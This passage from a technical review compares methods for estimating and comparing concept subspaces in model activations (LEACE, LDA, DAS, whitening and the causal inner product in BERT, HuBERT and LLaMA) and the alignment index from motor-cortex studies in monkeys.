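- **Leakage** is the accuracy for the concept on the remainder.
- **Purity** is the error rate for a second concept on the extracted part.
- **Interference** is the error rate for the second concept on the remainder.

Retention and purity should be high, and leakage and interference should be low. Naowarat and colleagues used separate data to fit the subspaces, train the classifiers and test them.

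Their first experiment used BERT activations for short biographies, labelled with two genders and 28 professions. These are the percentages for the profession subspace, with gender as the second concept:

| Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| LDA | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| PCA of class means | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
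| Covariance with labels | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Reference for a perfect subspace | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

The subspaces found by logistic regression and LEACE both contain nearly everything a classifier needs to predict profession. But a new classifier is still right 63.8% of the time after the logistic-regression subspace is removed, while after LEACE it does no better than always guessing the most common profession. The difference is even larger for gender. Retention is 99.3% with both methods, but leakage is 98.7% with logistic regression and 58.6% with LEACE, compared with 53.5% from guessing. BERT therefore has at least two distinct directions from which a classifier can read gender almost perfectly.

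LEACE has the same retention and purity as LDA, and nearly the same leakage and interference as label covariance. The algebra above predicts this, since LEACE reads a concept along the LDA directions and removes it along the mean differences. The LEACE and label-covariance subspaces are identical by principal angles, but a classifier can predict gender with 0.8% error from the part that label covariance extracts, compared with 26.6% from the part that LEACE extracts. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, both methods extract a multiple of the same vector for gender, but retention is 72.9% with label covariance and 95.9% with LEACE.

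PCA of class means should match label covariance exactly, and it comes close. The largest gap in the original BERT is for the gender subspace, where interference is 30.5% with PCA and 26.5% with label covariance. The methods probably differ because Naowarat and colleagues do not centre the class means, so PCA also removes the direction of the overall mean.

Erasing one concept can affect another more than the reverse, although principal angles are symmetric. Erasing the profession subspace with LEACE raises the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, while erasing the gender direction raises the error for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%.

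The second experiment used HuBERT, a speech model, and recordings of people reading audiobooks. The concepts were 39 phones (speech sounds) and the identity of the speaker. Purity is for the speaker subspace, with phones as the second concept:

| Method | Phone retention | Phone leakage | Speaker retention | Speaker leakage | Speaker purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 |
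| LDA | 82.5 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 63.6 | 88.3 |
| PCA of class means | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.1 | 54.3 | 38.7 |
| Covariance with labels | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 |
| LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 |
| Reference for a perfect subspace | 87.8 | 7.8 | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 |

Earlier studies used PCA of class means and concluded that phones and speakers occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces. The new results partly support this, because removing the speaker subspace raises the error for phones by at most 0.3 percentage points. But when the speaker subspace is estimated with PCA of class means, a classifier can still identify 61% of phones from that subspace alone, so even nearly orthogonal subspaces can contain information about more than one concept.

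None of the methods handled new speakers well. Naowarat and colleagues fitted the speaker subspaces on 40 people and tested them on 40 others. With LEACE, retention was 48.9% out of a possible 79.9%, and leakage was 54.4%, compared with 2.7% for guessing. When they fitted the subspace to the recordings they also used to train the classifiers, all four scores were close to ideal. LEACE guarantees complete erasure only for the data used to fit it. Even for phones, which were the same in every part of the data, leakage was 29.6% instead of 7.8%.

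They then fitted LEACE subspaces on 1,172 speakers and varied the number of dimensions, out of 768 in total:

| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

Larger subspaces capture more speaker information, but also more about phones. At 500 dimensions, leakage is fairly low, but two random subspaces of that size would have an expected overlap of 500/768, or about 0.65, so we could learn little about speakers from a high overlap.

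### Low overlap without movement

Two estimates of a concept subspace can have low overlap even when the concept has not moved. The estimates may come from different methods, but this can also happen when they come from the same method.

Suppose the mean difference is (1, 1) at two layers, but the variances within classes change from 100 and 1 to 1 and 100. The LDA direction then turns by 89 degrees, from (0.01, 1) to (1, 0.01). Something similar could easily happen in the residual stream, where each layer adds information about many other things. Conversely, if the mean difference changes from (1, 1) to (0.01, 1) and the variances go from 100 and 1 to being equal, the mean difference turns by 44 degrees while the LDA direction stays the same.

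Redundant information can also change the estimated subspace. Guerner and colleagues describe a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The choice of verb then reveals whether the subject is singular or plural, so erasing all information about number would require erasing the verb as well. If verb and number are correlated in one set of prompts and independent in another, the estimated subspaces can differ even though the model represents number in the same way.

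A more direct test is to remove the subspace fitted at one layer from the other layer's activations, then train new classifiers to measure how much information about the concept remains. If removing a layer-10 subspace at layer 20 leaves as little information as removing one fitted at layer 20, the layer-10 subspace still works for erasure there, whatever the angle between the two. Showing that a classifier can recover the concept from the subspace alone is weaker evidence, because in HuBERT even random subspaces of about the same size as the phone subspace allowed a classifier to identify 57.9% of phones.

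### Reading, erasing and causal use

LDA or logistic regression is the natural choice for reading a concept, for example to monitor a model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* notes that for Gaussian classes with the same covariance, no score separates the classes better than LDA's. The drawback is that the direction depends on the noise as well as the concept.

*LEACE* proves that a linear transformation hides a concept from every linear classifier exactly when it maps all the mean differences to zero. Their span is therefore the smallest subspace an eraser must remove. This span also shows most directly where the concept's values lie, and estimating it doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix.

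Neither approach shows where a model uses a concept. In BERT, classifiers read parts of speech best from fairly early layers, but *LEACE* reports that erasing part-of-speech information does the most damage at layer 11. A subspace that works for erasure may also fail to control the output. Guerner and colleagues used a one-dimensional LEACE subspace to change whether two language models wrote singular or plural verbs, but they could not control grammatical gender in French in the same way.

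DAS addresses causal use directly (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, 2023). It runs the model on two inputs, rotates both activations, copies k coordinates from one to the other, and rotates the result back. It trains the rotation so that copying changes the output as a simple hypothesis about the model predicts. The k copied directions span the concept subspace. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of copies that produce the predicted output.

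Their toy example shows why the rotation matters. A network computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1. It rotates the input (p, q) by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The hidden numbers are (−0.34, 0.94) when p = 0 and q = 1, and (0.60, 1.28) when both are 1. Replacing −0.34 with 0.60 in the first case gives a sum of 1.54, so the output stays "false" although p should now be 1. If we first rotate the hidden numbers back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is p itself, and copying it always works.

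Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that DAS performed best overall at locating such variables in language models. For the carried 1 in two-digit addition, DAS's interchange accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B averaged 54% across layers, compared with 37% for a PCA method that selects principal components by the effect of copying them. In Gemma-2 2B, however, DAS scored 31% and the PCA method 32%.

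### Can DAS find a subspace that the model does not use?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that copying activations along a direction from one input to another can change a model's output even when the model doesn't normally use that direction to represent the concept. The direction can combine a part that varies with the concept but has no effect on the output and a part that could affect the output but normally stays constant. Copying along the combined direction uses the variation in the first part to change the second, which then affects the output.

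Their smallest example is a network with three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), whose output is twice the second number plus the third. The output is therefore x, and it normally comes entirely from the third number. Copying the third number from an input of x′ changes the output to x′. So does copying along the diagonal between the first two, even though the first has no effect and the second is normally zero. The two directions are at right angles, but copying along either one gives the same output.

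Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Anna", and trained DAS to find a direction for the order of the names. Their main measure was how much copying reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average:

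| What they copied | Inside the layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of it that the MLP's output weights ignore. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passed the same test. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the attention heads responsible for copying the name.

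In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the developers of DAS object to the word "illusion" and to the evidence. They count the direction inside the MLP as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues consider a partial shift meaningful because several components usually contribute to an answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual knowledge, for training each direction on a single pair of facts. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentences.

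Wu and colleagues also argue that the test is faulty because it would reject the third hidden number in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. They calculate that only 20% of the effect remains after removing the disconnected part, but they use the shortened vector that is left. Makelov and colleagues copy along the line that this vector spans, which amounts to rescaling it to unit length, and the full effect remains. However, the diagonal direction also passes because both directions have the same connected part, so the toy network is too simple for the test to distinguish them.

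The two groups agree more closely on the measurements. Like Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues obtained an interchange accuracy of about 4% inside the MLP. In the residual stream they obtained 70%, compared with Makelov and colleagues' 74.8%. The objection is therefore less serious for concept subspaces in the residual stream. Copying the entire activation is still a useful check, because if copying only the subspace works when copying the entire activation does not, the subspace may depend on a pathway that the model normally leaves inactive.

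Even a DAS subspace that passes this check may not be unique. Before comparing DAS subspaces between layers, a researcher should train several at the same layer from different random starting points and treat their overlap as a ceiling, as with the split-half overlap.

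## How unequal variance and the choice of inner product change the angles

All the angles so far come from the ordinary dot product, which weights every direction equally. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so researchers sometimes rescale the activations before comparing subspaces. This is equivalent to choosing a different inner product, and it can make orthogonal subspaces nearly identical or vice versa.

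### Angles under a general inner product

An inner product assigns a number to each pair of vectors and so defines lengths and angles. In d dimensions, every inner product has the form xᵀMy, where M is a symmetric matrix and xᵀMx is positive for every non-zero x. The cosine of the angle between x and y is then

xᵀMy / √(xᵀMx · yᵀMy).

With M = I, this is the usual cosine similarity.

Knyazev and Argentati use the same repeated search for principal angles as before, but with xᵀMy in place of the dot product. We can always write M as LᵀL, so xᵀMy = (Lx)ᵀ(Ly), and the principal angles under M are the ordinary principal angles after multiplying every vector by L. We compute them by multiplying both bases by L, making each basis orthonormal again, and taking the SVD as usual. If we don't make the bases orthonormal again, the singular values are no longer cosines and can exceed 1. Knyazev's MATLAB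 function *subspacea* accepts M as a matrix or, to avoid storing a large matrix, as a function that multiplies vectors by M.

The most common choice is whitening, which gives activations equal variance in every direction. If S is their covariance matrix, whitening uses L = S^(−1/2), so M = S⁻¹.

Suppose the variance is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal before whitening. Afterwards they are (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), with a cosine of −0.98, so as lines they are only about 11 degrees apart. Their projection overlap rises from 0 to 0.96. Conversely, (10, 1) and (10, −1) start about 11 degrees apart and end up orthogonal.

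Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, list which quantities stay the same when the inner product changes. Any invertible linear map preserves the rank of a subspace, whether one subspace contains another, and how many dimensions two subspaces share. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve all principal angles. Because the number of shared dimensions stays the same, an angle of exactly zero is zero under every inner product, but any other angle can change.

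The inner product can also affect which subspace is chosen to represent a concept. PCA ranks directions by variance, so whitening before choosing k directions generally gives a different subspace from choosing k directions and then whitening. By contrast, the difference between two class means doesn't depend on an inner product.

### Does training single out the ordinary inner product?

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation λ with a vector γ for that token, called the unembedding vector. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that we can replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse. The scores stay the same because

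(A⁻ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ) = λᵀγ.

The angles between unembedding vectors change. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of angles over another.

The same argument would apply to the whole residual stream if every layer read it linearly. We could multiply everything the layers add to the stream by A and multiply the weights that read it by A⁻¹. Each layer would still receive the same input, since (WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh.

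Normalisation layers remove most of this freedom. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a layer's input vector h by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. We can absorb the gains into the weights that follow, but the division depends on the ordinary length of h. To keep the outputs the same, A must preserve all lengths up to a common factor, so it must be a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform rescaling. None of these changes principal angles. LayerNorm, an older alternative, ignores the component of h along (1, 1, …, 1), so this argument applies only after we remove that component.

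After the final normalisation, we can again change the inner product without changing the model's output. To do this, we rotate the whole stream, choose new gains and adjust the unembedding vectors to compensate. A rotation and a set of gains can together produce any inner product, so the angles between unembedding vectors are still arbitrary. We have less freedom in models that also use these vectors to represent the input tokens, because adjusting them would also change the input.

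Queries and keys, the vectors that attention uses to match token positions, can similarly be transformed without changing attention. Attention depends on the dot product qᵀk, which stays the same when Yao and colleagues multiply every query by an invertible matrix and every key by that matrix's inverse transpose. Many models encode position by rotating pairs of coordinates, which permits fewer of these transformations, but we can still change the angles by rescaling each pair separately.

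KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys with high cosine similarity to others, could therefore discard different tokens in two versions of a model with identical outputs. Yao and colleagues suggest replacing the cosine with the squared distance (k₁ − k₂)ᵀΩ(k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries. This distance equals the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other, and it is the same in both versions.

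The optimiser's path also depends on the coordinates. Plain gradient descent follows an equivalent path if we rotate the coordinates but a different one if we stretch them. Weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero, favours some equivalent sets of weights over others. The widely used Adam optimiser scales each weight's step separately, so even a rotation changes its path. Training therefore doesn't choose at random among equivalent coordinate systems, but this doesn't guarantee that angles in the resulting system reflect meaning. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained model is a fact about that model, but they argue that researchers need to show that it recurs across training runs before generalising from it.

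### Directions to add and directions to read

A researcher can steer a model by adding a vector v to its activation vector h, or read a concept from h by training a probe, a linear classifier with a weight vector w that computes wᵀh. Both v and w are lists of d numbers, but they change differently when an invertible matrix A transforms the activations. If h becomes Ah, then v becomes Av, since A(h + v) = Ah + Av. The weights must become A⁻ᵀw to keep the probe's output the same, because (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(Ah) = wᵀh.

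Whitening in the example divides the first coordinate of v by 10 but multiplies the first coordinate of w by 10. If both vectors start as (1, 1), v becomes (0.1, 1) and w becomes (10, 1). The product wᵀv is still 2, but the angle between the vectors grows from 0 to 79 degrees. In the earlier comparison of a mean difference with an LDA direction, both vectors instead become (0.1, 1), so the 44-degree angle between them disappears.

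Class means and the directions in which a layer writes to the stream transform like v, while probe weights and the directions from which a layer reads transform like w. Applying the same whitening matrix to both kinds is therefore a mistake. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert probe weights into steering directions consistently in every coordinate system. The conversion requires an inner product, so a cosine between a probe and a steering vector always depends on one, even if the paper reporting the cosine doesn't mention it.

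### How anisotropy raises overlap

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, summarise earlier findings that transformer activations cluster in a narrow cone. A few coordinates with very large variance cause much of this anisotropy, and these coordinates are often linked to token frequency.

Activations that lie in a cone share a large mean vector. If the mean accounts for half of each activation's squared length and the rest is unrelated, the typical cosine between two activations is 0.5. Without centring, the mean can also take up one dimension of every concept subspace. At rank 4, this shared dimension alone raises the projection overlap between unrelated concepts to about 0.25.

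Centring removes the common mean but doesn't reduce the variance of the large coordinates. Suppose three coordinates vary so much that they dominate the sampling noise in the class means. PCA will tend to include all three for any concept, so two unrelated subspaces of rank 10 will have an overlap of about 0.3. Collecting more prompts reduces this noise, but real differences along the same coordinates can remain. For instance, the words for two unrelated concepts may both vary in frequency.

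### Comparing the remedies

Suppose that the variances along three coordinates are 9, 1 and 1. Two concepts have the directions (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), so each has a coordinate of its own but both depend heavily on the first. The usual remedies give very different answers:

| Treatment | Cosine | Projection overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Whitening, covariance shrunk halfway | 0.77 | 0.59 |
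| Whitening | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Removing the top component | 0 | 0 |

Removing the top component is the right choice if the first coordinate describes only something irrelevant, such as word frequency. If it carries part of both concepts, removing the component deletes what they share. Choosing how many components to remove raises the same problems as choosing the rank of a concept subspace.

Whitening keeps every direction but gives all of them equal variance, including those that contain mostly noise. It also requires a good estimate of the covariance matrix. As with LDA, the estimate has no inverse if there are fewer prompts than dimensions. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the estimated variances still range from about 0.09 to 2.9 even with 8,192 independent prompts and 4,096 dimensions. Whitening would then stretch some directions nearly six times as much as others, although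 none of them needs correction.

Shrinkage reduces this error by mixing the estimated covariance Ŝ with equal variance in every direction:

(1 − α)Ŝ + α(tr Ŝ / d)I.

At α = 0 this gives full whitening, and at α = 1 it gives the ordinary angles. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data to make the covariance estimate as accurate as possible on average. That value may not be the best one for estimating the inverse covariance or the angles, so it helps to check whether the conclusion changes with α.

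When two layers are compared, both subspaces need the same whitening matrix. In the earlier LDA example, the mean difference stayed at (1, 1) while the two variances swapped between layers. Whitening each layer with its own covariance gives (0.1, 1) and (1, 0.1), which are 79 degrees apart. Whitening both layers with the average of the two covariance matrices gives the correct angle of zero.

Another option is to keep the ordinary angles and compare them with a covariance-matched null. Unlike whitening, this leaves the overlap score unchanged and adjusts only the baseline for judging whether it is high. If a single known covariance matrix describes both layers, whitening gives the null's random draws equal variance in every direction, so their expected overlap returns to k/d.

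### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch look for an inner product that reflects meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. For example, a word can be English or French and male or female in any combination. A causal inner product makes the two concepts' directions orthogonal for every such pair.

For a concept such as male to female, they average the differences between the unembedding vectors of word pairs such as "king" and "queen". If G is the matrix whose columns are these averages, each scaled to length 1 under M, the argument runs as follows:

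1. Under a causal inner product M, multiplying a concept's unembedding direction by M gives the direction to add to the final activation. Adding it changes that concept but no separable one.
2. For a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French says little about whether it is male or female. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore assume that projections of the vocabulary onto the steering directions for separable concepts are uncorrelated.
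3. If there are d mutually separable concepts whose directions span the space, this assumption implies M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D, where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries.
4. Setting D = I gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

The result is whitening with the covariance of the vocabulary vectors instead of the activations. The vocabulary is the entire population, so this covariance has no sampling error. Step 4 is the weak point because Park, Choe and Veitch have no principle for choosing D, which has d free entries. Step 3 also needs thousands of mutually separable concepts, and they tested 27.

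In LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs of these 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under the new inner product. The exceptions mostly made sense, since related verb forms and language pairs overlapped. Steering also worked as predicted in the paper's examples. After "Long live the", adding the male-to-female direction made "queen" the most likely next word. It raised the score of "queen" relative to "king" but barely changed the score of "King" relative to "king".

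Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to hierarchies. The extended theory predicts that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", since making a text more about animals shouldn't favour mammals over birds. They tested this in Gemma-2B on hundreds of categories from WordNet, a dictionary database, and found cosines close to zero, though not under the ordinary inner product.

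Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, use the causal inner product for words that consist of several tokens, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from it. But Park and colleagues say that their method of estimating this inner product works only at the final layer, and that the geometry of the internal layers is an open question. The causal inner product therefore has no established justification for concept subspaces in a model's middle layers.

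### Do random concepts look orthogonal too?

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reran the published code on other categories. Joy and sadness appeared orthogonal, although the researchers expected opposites to point in opposite directions. They also got orthogonal vectors from categories made of random objects, and from animal categories when they replaced the model's unembedding vectors with random numbers.

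Their explanation is that whitening pushes the vocabulary vectors towards being orthogonal to each other. In a space with as many dimensions as tokens, it can make them exactly orthogonal, and then any invented hierarchy fits the theory. Take three tokens with perpendicular vectors a, b and c of length 1, and represent a made-up category by their average, p = (a + b + c)/3. The dot product of p with a is 1/3, and so is p's squared length, so p is orthogonal to a − p. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the vectors, which doesn't give zero, but the argument works with the average.)

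Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its vocabulary vectors can't all be orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that they will still be nearly orthogonal, because random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.02. Their argument assumes that the model's whitened vectors behave like random ones, which the experiments were partly meant to test.

One of the authors of the hierarchy paper replied in the comments on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. The reply pointed out that the plot for joy and sadness had never included an estimated vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, the cosine was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors. The author agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper added several:

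- **A random parent.** Replacing "animal" with an unrelated category gave cosines far from zero. High dimensions alone can't explain the original result, because if c and p are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between c − p and p is about −0.71.
- **Shuffled vocabulary vectors.** Assigning the vectors to the wrong words still gave orthogonality. This supports the critique, because the words for "mammal" are still a subset of those for "animal", and the calculation with averages shows that this is enough.
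- **Shuffled vectors with separate samples.** Park and colleagues then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so the child's words were no longer all in the parent's sample. The shuffled cosines moved to around −0.2, while those from the real model stayed near zero.

The last comparison is good evidence that the real vocabulary vectors reflect the hierarchy. The original plots are still not evidence of this, because they would have looked much the same for nonsense categories. The comparison also doesn't show that separable concepts in general are orthogonal. The critics welcomed the new controls but were still concerned about steering, because under an inner product that doesn't represent joy and sadness as opposites, there is no single direction from one to the other.

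### Do concepts lie in low-variance directions?

Acharya and colleagues tested whether the causal inner product helps transfer concepts between languages. They fitted a rotation from one language's vectors to another's, used it to carry over a concept direction, and measured the cosine between the result and the direction estimated in the second language. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the vocabulary covariance beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of cases. Whitening with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors beat it in 51.0%, so the comparison gives no evidence that the causal directions help. But neither version improved the average cosine by more than about 0.001, which left little benefit for the choice of directions to explain.

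They then examined where 27 concept directions lie relative to the eigenvectors of the vocabulary matrix. For each concept, they averaged the differences in final-layer activations between paired words. Starting from the highest-variance eigenvector, they measured how much of the total variance they had passed by the time they had covered half of the direction's squared length. A higher figure means that more of the concept lies in low-variance directions:

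| Model | Concept directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.996 | 0.790 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.927 | 0.849 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.908 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.620 | 0.736 |
| Mean of 17 models | 0.926 | 0.758 |

In all but three of the 17 models (OLMoE and the two Llama 3.2 models), the concept directions aligned more with low-variance directions than random directions did. Acharya and colleagues report that a second measure, which they call Gini deviation, is negative for all 17. This result is weaker evidence because random directions also score below zero in the models where they give a baseline.

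The differences between unembedding vectors for the same kinds of word pairs instead tended to lie along high-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues suggest that transformers rotate meaning into lower-variance directions as they process text. The causal inner product offers a simpler explanation, since it multiplies an unembedding direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ to get the matching activation direction. As in the LDA example, this can turn (1, 1) into (0.01, 1), which lies almost entirely along the low-variance axis.

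To test the effect on the model's output, they split each concept vector into parts and added each part to the activations separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, the part in the top tenth of the eigenvectors raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 383%, while the part in the bottom tenth raised it by 223%. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not. They chose which steering strengths to highlight after seeing the results.

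These findings don't show which components a researcher can safely remove from activations, because "variance" here refers to the vocabulary vectors. An axis can have high variance in the vocabulary vectors but low variance in the activations. For example, stretching the vocabulary vectors tenfold along one axis and shrinking the final activations tenfold along it raises the first variance and lowers the second, but leaves the model's outputs unchanged. To check whether removing the top components would damage a concept subspace, a researcher needs to measure how much of that subspace lies in the top components of the activations at the layer where the removal would happen.

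## Overlap weighted by variance

Principal angles ignore how much the activations vary along each direction. Once a researcher has chosen the two subspaces, a direction with 1% of the variance counts as much as one with 60%. If a concept's main direction stays the same between two layers and a minor one turns by 90 degrees, projection overlap falls as much as if the main direction had turned instead. Whitening doesn't help, because it makes all the variances equal. The alternative is to use the variances as weights.

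### The alignment index

The usual weighted score comes from neuroscience, where Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, called it the alignment index. Take two conditions, X and Y, such as two contexts. Let C be the covariance matrix of the activations in X, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let the columns of D be the first k principal components of Y. The index is

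tr(DᵀCD) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ).

The numerator is the variance of X that lies inside Y's subspace. The denominator is the variance of X that its first k principal components capture, which is the most any k-dimensional subspace could capture.

We can write the numerator as λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂ + …, where cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between the i-th eigenvector of C and Y's subspace. Each squared cosine is therefore weighted by the variance along its eigenvector. If the first k eigenvalues all equal v and the rest are zero, the numerator is v times the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles and the denominator is kv, so the ratio is the projection overlap.

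The two scores differ when the variances are unequal. Suppose that X has a variance of 90 along e₁, 10 along e₂ and none elsewhere. Y's plane contains only one of these two directions, and its other direction is e₃. Projection overlap is 0.5 in every case, but the index is 0.9 if Y's plane contains e₁ and 0.1 if it contains e₂:

| Variances in Y | X's variance in Y's plane | Y's variance in X's plane | Projection overlap |
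|---|---|---|---|
| 90 along e₁, 10 along e₃ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 along e₁, 90 along e₃ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 90 along e₂, 10 along e₃ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 along e₂, 90 along e₃ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The second and third rows show that the index is asymmetric. Unlike principal angles, it depends on which condition supplies the variance and which supplies the subspace, so a paper should give both values or explain why only one matters.

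The numerator also includes variance outside X's first k components. If X varies equally in all d directions, every k-dimensional subspace captures the same amount of variance, so the index is 1 even when D is orthogonal to the components that PCA happened to return for X. For any X, a uniformly random k-dimensional subspace captures k/d of the total variance on average, so its expected index is k/d divided by the share of variance in X's first k components. With d = 4,096, k = 10 and a share of 30%, the expected index is 0.008, compared with 0.0024 for projection overlap.

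### Orthogonal but linked

Elsayed and colleagues wanted to know whether motor cortex uses the same dimensions to prepare a movement and to carry it out. They trained two monkeys to wait for a cue and then reach for one of eight targets arranged in a circle. They recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other. Each axis of the activation space is one neuron's firing rate.

They compared two 300-millisecond windows, one while the monkey was waiting and one around the start of the reach. Before running PCA, they rescaled the neurons so that the most active ones would not dominate the variance. They also subtracted the average over all targets at each moment, leaving only the differences between targets. They kept ten components per window and measured how much of the preparatory variance lay in the movement subspace.

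The index was close to zero in both monkeys. Elsayed and colleagues compared it with 10,000 random draws from a null matched to the covariance of activity across the whole task. The index was significantly below the null, so the two subspaces were closer to orthogonal than random subspaces within the space that the neurons use.

Most neurons were active during both preparation and movement, so this result did not come from separate groups of neurons for each stage. Instead, the neurons that varied together changed between stages. The correlation between two neurons during preparation explained only about a tenth of the variation in their correlation during movement.

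The result also contradicted four existing models of motor cortex. In three of them, the preparatory dimensions lay wholly or partly inside a larger movement subspace. Preparatory variance inside the movement subspace raises the index, which was significantly higher in all four models than in the monkeys.

The preparatory and movement stages were related even though their subspaces were nearly orthogonal. Elsayed and colleagues found a two-dimensional preparatory subspace and a four-dimensional movement subspace that were exactly orthogonal and each held about 70% of the variance in its own window. They then fitted a linear map from each target's preparatory state to its movement state. The map explained 95% of the variance in one monkey and 97% in the other, and it also worked well for targets left out of the fit.

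They call this arrangement "orthogonal but linked". It is a clear example of two different spans whose internal structures are related. The linear map is weaker evidence that preparatory activity produces the later activity, because if both subspaces represent the target's position on its circle, a linear map will connect them whether or not one drives the other.

### Later work on motor cortex

Two later studies repeated the result and proposed explanations for it. Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin (2021), in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, found a low index in two monkeys, with k set so that the preparatory components held 80% of the variance. They then trained artificial networks to produce reaches. The networks had a similarly low index when feedback steered their preparation by correcting mainly the errors that would affect the movement. When the networks received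 a constant input instead, the index was close to that of random subspaces.

Part of their explanation is that activity grows at the start of a movement. In a stable, nearly linear network, activity can't keep growing along its initial direction, so it has to rotate away from the prepared state. When Kao and colleagues built equivalent networks without this growth, the index between the prepared states and the movement rose, as they had predicted.

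*Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* (Bachschmid-Romano, Hatsopoulos and colleagues, 2023) starts from individual neurons, each of which fires most for a preferred direction of reach. Between preparation and movement, the preferred directions had a correlation of only 0.4, and the strength of the preference had a correlation of 0.3. Like the recordings, a recurrent network with matching tuning had an index far below that of random subspaces. When every neuron had the same strength of preference, the subspaces overlapped more.

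The index can also be high in motor cortex. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys to push on a fixed handle with a force that followed a moving target. The direction of the force never changed, but the index between groups of force patterns ranged from 0.14 to 0.81 in one monkey and from 0.33 to 0.81 in the other. Slow waves and slow ramps, which probably call for the same strategy, had an index of 0.81 in both monkeys. For slow ramps and fast waves, it was 0.36 in one monkey and 0.44 in the other.

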